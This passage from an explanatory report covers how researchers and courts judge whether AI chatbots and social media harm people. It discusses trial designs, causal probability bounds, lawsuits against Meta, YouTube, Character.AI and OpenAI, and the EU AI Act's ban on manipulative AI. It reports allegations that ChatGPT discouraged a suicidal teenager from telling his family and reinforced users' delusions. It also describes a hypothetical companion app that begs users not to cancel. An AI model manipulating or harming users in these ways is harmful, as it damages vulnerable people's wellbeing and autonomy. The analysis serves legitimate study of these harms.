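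This method doesn't need non-users, because it compares each teenager's hours of heavier and lighter use. But the comparisons aren't randomized, and a teenager may open Instagram because her mood is already changing. The first study also had only about 34 responses per person. Taken alone, a correlation based on so few responses has a standard error of about 0.17, so it is hard to be sure which group a particular teenager belongs to. Associations over a few hours are also weak evidence of how a teenager is affected by years of use or by her friends' use.

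### Paid to quit alone, or paying for everyone to quit

People may keep using a product that they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) with more than 1,000 American college students, using offers that could lead to real payments. They asked TikTok users three questions about a four-week break from the app.

1. How much would we have to pay you to quit while everyone else carries on? The average was $59.
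2. How much would we have to pay you to quit if the other participating students at your university were quitting too? The average was $40.
3. Would you pay, or need to be paid, for all the participating students to quit, including you? On average, users would pay $28.

The averages for Instagram were $47, $36 and $10. Combining the TikTok figures shows how much better or worse off the average user expected to be than if everyone kept using the app.

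| | Others carry on | Others quit |
|---|---|---|
| She carries on | $0 | +$68 |
| She quits | −$59 | +$28 |

The $68 is the $28 she gains when everyone quits plus the $40 she would need to be paid to give up TikTok herself. She prefers to keep using it whatever the others do, but she would rather everyone quit than everyone carry on. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

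The students may have disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, whose users didn't want everyone to quit. Students also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass Instagram break would happen, but those who thought it more likely were keener on it. The study measures what students expected, and they may have been wrong about how a month without TikTok would feel.

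AI could create a similar trap. A student might prefer that nobody in her course used AI to write essays, but not want to be the only one writing without it if the professor grades on a curve. If a trial took away only her AI, her grades would fall. If the whole class lost it, her grades might stay the same and her writing might improve. Researchers could easily adapt Bursztyn and colleagues' questions to AI, and the answers would show whether people think they are in such a trap.

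### Finding an uneven launch for AI

Television took over a decade to spread across the United States, but a company can release a chatbot in most of the world on the same day. Access is still uneven where schools, employers or health services have to buy it. The 19-university trial of instructor-designed tools assigned whole classes, so its result included the effect of students helping their classmates. But both groups already had ordinary chatbots, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of first getting access to AI.

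Felton suggests studying widespread access to generative AI with cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole groups such as schools. Researchers could also randomize within schools, offering an AI companion to a randomly chosen 80% of students in some schools and to nobody in others. They could measure spillover by comparing the students who weren't offered the companion in the first set of schools with the students in the second set. They could measure the effect of widespread access by comparing all the students in the two sets.

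Such a trial would have to be large, because students in the same school resemble one another. With m students per school and a correlation of ρ between schoolmates' outcomes, researchers need

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many students as they would if they randomized individuals. With 100 students per school and a correlation of 0.05, that is about six times as many, so 3,000 students in 30 schools provide about as much information as 500 would in an ordinary trial. Students who already use another companion at home would also weaken the contrast.

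Other sudden changes in access are harder to use.

- Outages. A company's servers fail for reasons that have nothing to do with any one user, so researchers could compare students whose deadlines fell during an outage with those whose deadlines came a day later. This would show how much people rely on AI, but a few hours without it can't undo a year's influence.
- Bans. Researchers can compare a country that blocks a chatbot with its neighbors, but only if people don't get around the block, as they did in Italy.
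- Age limits. In November 2025, the companion platform Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats. Researchers could compare users just below and just above the limit, who should be very similar. But a user who was a month short of 18 loses only a month of access. To study the effect of losing a year, they would have to compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who differ in other ways. Some of the younger users will also lie about their age or move to another app.
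- Model changes. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, researchers could compare its users' posts before and after with those of people using other chatbots. This shows the effect of changing a companion that people already know, which may be quite different from the effect of never having had the feature.

All of these except the outage can last long enough for people to adjust, but none brings back a society without AI. If a ban removes one chatbot for six months, teachers still set homework they designed for students with AI, and friends who drifted apart may not reconnect.

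The technology also changes faster than long studies can finish. Kearney and Levine measured children's progress in 1980, 11 years after Sesame Street began. A similar study of children who start using an AI companion in 2026 would have results in 2037, when the 2026 model may no longer be in use. Older media had this problem too. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that their results concern 1950s television, and Facebook had no news feed when it opened at Harvard.

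One solution is to study features that are likely to outlast any particular model, such as whether a tutor gives hints or answers, or how warm a companion is. Another is to recruit new users every year. In 2028, people who started in 2026 and people who started in 2027 would be using the same model but would have used AI for different lengths of time. Comparing each group one year after it started would hold the length of use constant and vary the model. Both comparisons are imperfect because people who start later may differ from those who started earlier, and more of their friends already use AI when they start.

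## Can it be shown that an AI harmed one particular person?

Trials, surveys and staggered launches measure AI's effects on groups, but a parent, a judge or a user wants to know whether it harmed one particular person. Suppose that in a year-long randomized trial, 12% of people given a chatbot become depressed, compared with 8% of people without one. Ada was given the chatbot and became depressed. To know whether the chatbot caused her depression, we would need to know whether she would have become depressed without it.

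Nobody can observe whether an AI harmed one particular person, but the trial limits how probable it is. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without an exposure, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest limits that data can place on it without assumptions about how the exposure works.

### From a trial to one affected user

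Imagine 100 people with the chatbot, 12 of whom become depressed. Because a coin toss decided who got it, we can expect that about 8 of these 100 would have become depressed without it. Even if all 8 are among the 12, the chatbot must have caused the other 4 cases. If we know nothing else about Ada, the probability that hers is one of them is at least 4/12, or one-third. In general,

probability of necessity ≥ (risk with the AI − risk without it) / risk with the AI = 1 − 1 / relative risk,

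where the relative risk is the risk with the AI divided by the risk without it, here 1.5.

The probability is exactly one-third if the chatbot never prevents depression, an assumption epidemiologists call "no prevention." This may be reasonable for asbestos, but it is doubtful for a chatbot, which could cause depression in some people and prevent it in others. The table shows three possibilities.

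| Out of 100 people | Chatbot prevents no cases | Prevents 4 | Prevents 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed with or without it | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Depressed only with it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Depressed only without it | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Not depressed either way | 88 | 84 | 80 |
| Probability of necessity | 33% | 67% | 100% |

In every column, 12 people become depressed with the chatbot and 8 without it, so the trial's results fit every column equally well. The more people the chatbot protects, the more of its depressed users must have become depressed because of it. The last column is far-fetched, but ruling it out requires knowing how chatbots affect people, which can't be learned from the trial's percentages.

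If the chatbot had doubled the risk, from 8% to 16%, it would have caused at least 8 of the 16 cases. With any larger increase, an affected user would more likely than not have been fine without the chatbot, which meets the usual standard of proof in civil suits. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2. They call this conservative, because the true probability of causation may be higher than the formula's minimum.

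An AI can therefore be more likely than not the cause of a harm even when the relative risk is below 2. With Ada's chatbot, the probability that it was the cause could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Even an AI that lowers a risk overall can be the cause in a particular case. The tutor that gave full solutions reduced the failure rate from 50% to 20%, but half of the students who failed with it would have passed on their own.

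The calculation also assumes the risks are known exactly. If the trial had 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference would run from about 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the true minimum could be close to zero.

Treating depression as a yes-or-no outcome also hides some harms. If Ada would have become depressed in November without the chatbot but became depressed in March with it, the probability of necessity over the whole year is zero, even though her depression began eight months earlier. The chatbot may also have turned a mild depression into a severe one, which a yes-or-no outcome would miss. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the calculation to graded outcomes, so that it covers the probability that a person with severe symptoms would otherwise have had milder ones.

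### Knowing more about the person

The minimum depends on what we know about Ada. Suppose that 10% of the people in the trial lived alone and had few friends. Among them, 30% became depressed with the chatbot and 10% without it. Among everyone else, 10% became depressed with it and about 7.8% without it. If Ada was one of the isolated people, the minimum rises from about 33% to about 67%. If she wasn't, it falls to about 22%.

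Both figures come from the same trial, which leaves room for argument. Ada's lawyer will describe her as isolated, and the company's lawyer will point out that she had been depressed before or mostly used the chatbot for work. Each extra detail makes the comparison group more like Ada but smaller, until nobody is left in it.

Records of who chooses to use a product can sometimes narrow the range much further. Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who had chosen to take a drug. In a clinical trial, 16 of every 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 without it, so the minimum probability that it killed him is 2/16, or 12.5%. But among people who decided for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

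These records change the probability of necessity to 100%. According to the trial, 28 of those 2,000 people would have died if none of them had taken the drug. In the records, 28 people who didn't take it died, so nobody who took it would have died without it. The drug must have killed both of its users who died, including Mr. A.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the result is very sensitive to them. If 15 people in the trial had died without the drug, rather than 14, the minimum would fall from 100% to zero. An AI company could combine trials with usage records in the same way, but it would need very precise figures, and its trial participants would have to resemble its customers. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) proposes another way to narrow the range, using what is known about how the causes are connected.

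### Evidence from one person's life

Group data treat Ada as a random member of some group. Researchers can also look for evidence in her own life.

In an n-of-1 trial, one person switches a treatment on and off repeatedly. Suppose Ada does this for 12 weeks, tossing a coin in each pair of weeks to decide which one includes the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect, the chance that she would be lonelier in the chatbot week of all six pairs is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Such a result would be good evidence that the chatbot makes Ada herself lonelier in the weeks she uses it, though she knows which weeks those are and her expectations may affect how she feels.

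Single-person trials suit effects that start and stop quickly. A lasting change in someone's development breaks both of Holland's requirements for measuring the same unit twice, because people change with time and a week without the AI leaves most of its earlier effect in place. A student who has missed a year of practice can't return to the same age and repeat the year. It would also be wrong to give a chatbot back to someone it may have driven to despair just to test its effect.

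Another approach is to compare the person's outcome with a forecast based on their past. If the student with the AI tutor was on course for 70 and scored 66, the shortfall suggests that something lowered her score by 4 points. But forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Suppose that illness, friendships, new teachers and other influences move her score up or down by about 2 points each month, and that these changes last. The forecast's typical error is then 2 × √n points after n months. A 4-point shortfall would stand out after one month, when the typical error is 2 points, but not after a year, when it is 6.9 points.

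A matched comparison uses other people to account for what normally happens during the year. If no single person is similar enough to the student, researchers can average several people to create a synthetic person whose past matches hers. In this invented case, two classmates who never used the tutor are enough.

| | Three earlier tests | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 50, 54, 60 | 66 |
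| Classmate A | 46, 52, 56 | 66 |
| Classmate B | 54, 56, 64 | 74 |
| Average of A and B | 50, 54, 60 | 70 |

To judge whether a 4-point gap between a student and her synthetic version is unusual, researchers can also build synthetic versions of students who didn't use the tutor and measure their gaps. If 6 out of 20 of those students also end up at least 4 points from their synthetic versions, her gap isn't unusual. Researchers developed synthetic comparisons mainly for regions and countries, whose averages are much steadier than one teenager's test scores. Matching on the past also can't account for something that happened to her alone in the same year, such as her parents' divorce. And the method needs people who don't use AI, who are becoming hard to find.

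Chat logs record the suspected cause in detail. They can show when a person first mentioned feeling hopeless, how many hours a night that person spent chatting, and what the chatbot said. If the hopelessness came before the first chat, the chatbot didn't start it but may have made it worse.

Logs are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the AI. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a father describes conversations between ChatGPT and his 15-year-old son, who later died. He says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The count is evidence that the conversations dwelt on an idea, but it doesn't show whether the boy would have reached the same idea through books or friends.

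The most useful log entries are those that show what a person was about to do before the AI changed their mind. If Ada writes that she is going to call her sister and the chatbot persuades her not to, we know fairly well what she would otherwise have done, at least that evening. Slow change seldom leaves such an entry, because if Ada gradually stops thinking of calling her sister, she won't mention the calls she might have made.

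### How courts put the question

In most American civil suits, a plaintiff has to show that the harm would probably not have happened "but for" the defendant's wrongful conduct. This test resembles the probability of necessity, but in a negligence case the baseline is what would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. That may mean a safer chatbot rather than no chatbot.

Suppose Ada became depressed while using a chatbot, and the risk of depression is 12% with that chatbot, 11% with a carefully designed version and 8% with none. The probability that she would have avoided depression is at least one-third if she had used no chatbot and at least one-twelfth if she had used the careful version. She might therefore have good reason to regret using a chatbot but still have a weak negligence case.

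Lawyers also separate general causation, which is whether a product can cause this kind of harm in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in this plaintiff. Randomized trials mostly provide evidence about general causation. To establish specific causation, an expert witness will often list the possible causes and try to rule out all but one. That can work for a rare cancer with few known causes, but depression usually has several causes acting together, so ruling out one doesn't show that another was the only cause.

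California courts, which are hearing many of the cases about chatbots and social media, ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the state's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. Courts can drop that rule when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, which avoids the preemption problem that troubles philosophers.

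### The first social media verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

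The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. According to MLex, her lawyers said the jurors split ten to two. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that they awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

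Jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, because Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In effect, they had to imagine a Kaley who saw similar material on a platform without the addictive features. There is much less evidence about the effects of changing a platform in this way than about the effects of quitting it. The deactivation experiments compared using Facebook and Instagram with not using them, so they can't isolate the effect of autoplay or an endless feed.

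Meta argued that Kaley's turbulent home life explained her difficulties and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. A difficult childhood makes it more likely that she would have struggled anyway, but it doesn't show that she would have struggled as much, and her claim was that the platforms had made existing problems worse. YouTube argued that she had spent an average of only about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. That is a good argument about Shorts but a weaker one about the rest of YouTube, where she may have spent hours as a small child.

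After the verdict, Meta asked the court to throw it out. Meta argued that harmful posts by other users were the main cause of her injuries, according to Legal Examiner's *Google Settles with School District as Meta Appeals Landmark Verdict*. But posts and design can both be causes. If an endless feed harmed her by showing her more upsetting posts than she would otherwise have seen, removing either the feed or the posts would have helped.

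Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) attacks the verdict on general causation, arguing that experts reject the science behind it. Experiments on quitting do show small average effects, but they studied adults who gave up a platform for a few weeks, and a small average can include a few people who suffer badly. The research therefore neither establishes nor refutes the jury's conclusion about a girl who started using social media at 6.

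The verdict may still be overturned. The trial judge upheld it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* predicts that they will argue that the evidence linking specific features to the plaintiff's injuries was too weak.

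### Why settlements leave the question open

Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar cases are worth. Since then, two more planned test trials have ended without a verdict. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff in a trial planned for July, and that she then dropped her claims against Meta. In the autumn, all four companies settled with two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, whose cases were due to be heard by the same jury.

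A settlement is not an admission of liability, and when its terms are confidential, outsiders learn little about what either side believed. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defenses on causation because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed someone. He said they are settling even cases they might win to avoid a huge verdict. Meta also agreed in August to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, but that agreement isn't a finding that Instagram harmed any particular child.

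Eric Goldman, another law professor, compares bellwether trials to statistical sampling and says that settlements deprive both sides of the data. Settlements may also bias the sample of cases that reach trial. If companies settle the cases they are most likely to lose, the remaining trials will make the products look safer than they are. If plaintiffs with weak cases accept small payments, the products will look more dangerous than they are.

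The evidence jurors hear also matters. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether to tell them about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Jurors who don't hear about it might picture an unrealistically happy life without social media, while those who do might blame the family for everything, even if the platforms made a bad situation worse.

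### The chatbot cases

The best-known suit over a companion chatbot ended without a decision on causation. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim, so the ruling wasn't a finding that the chatbot caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

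In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually treated software as a service, not a product, which could defeat a strict products liability claim. It says the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

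Both sides in *Raine* rely on the chat logs. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam when he thought about letting his family find out what he was planning. If a jury accepts this, it would be unusually direct evidence of how things could have gone differently, because his parents could have stepped in. OpenAI answered that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His earlier thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. They also mean that a bad reply could make a great difference to him.

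The case is now one of twelve suits that a San Francisco court coordinated in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. Coordination saves time on shared legal questions, but each family will still have to show what happened to one person. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes these suits as echoing many of the claims against Meta.

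| Case | Position in early December 2026 | Has a court found that the product harmed someone? |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict, under appeal | Yes, a jury did |
| Trial planned for July | Settled with three companies, dropped against Meta | No |
| Kadence and Shawna | Settled | No |
| Garcia against Character Technologies | Settled | No |
| Raine against OpenAI | Part of the coordinated suits, which continue | No |
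| Eight states against OpenAI | Filed in October | No |

### Decisions people "would not have otherwise taken"

The EU's AI Act uses a counterfactual test to ban one kind of AI influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to take one that they "would not have otherwise taken." The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

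The Act doesn't define "otherwise," as Tappin pointed out, but its wording attributes the decision to impaired judgment. This suggests that the natural baseline is the same person facing the same choice without the manipulative technique. Suppose a woman tries to cancel a companion app, the companion begs her not to abandon it, and she keeps paying. We should compare this with what she would have done if the app had simply let her cancel, not with a life in which she never installed it.

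The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act draw on EU consumer law, which uses almost the same wording about purchases as the Act does about AI. Under consumer law, authorities consider how a practice is likely to affect an average consumer and don't have to prove that it changed a particular person's mind. If they read the AI Act the same way, they could act on evidence about groups. The effect on an average consumer may be a poor guide to the effect on someone who is very lonely, though a neighboring provision of the Act bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

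Slow influence fits the test less well. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses humanlike cues to make people attached to it, which can lead to harms including suicidal behavior. But the ban still requires a decision, and someone who calls her friends a little less each month may never decide to give them up. If two years with a companion have also changed what she values, as happened with Nina, her latest choice may count as well informed under her new standards.

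The ban has applied since February 2025, and since that August authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No published decision seems to have applied Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot's influence on its users, so the choice of baseline remains untested.

A regulator could run a randomized trial of the companion that begs users not to cancel. If 30% of users who try to cancel keep paying when the companion begs, and 20% do when it doesn't, then at least 10 in every 100 kept paying because of the begging. The regulator could be confident that these users exist but could not identify any of them.
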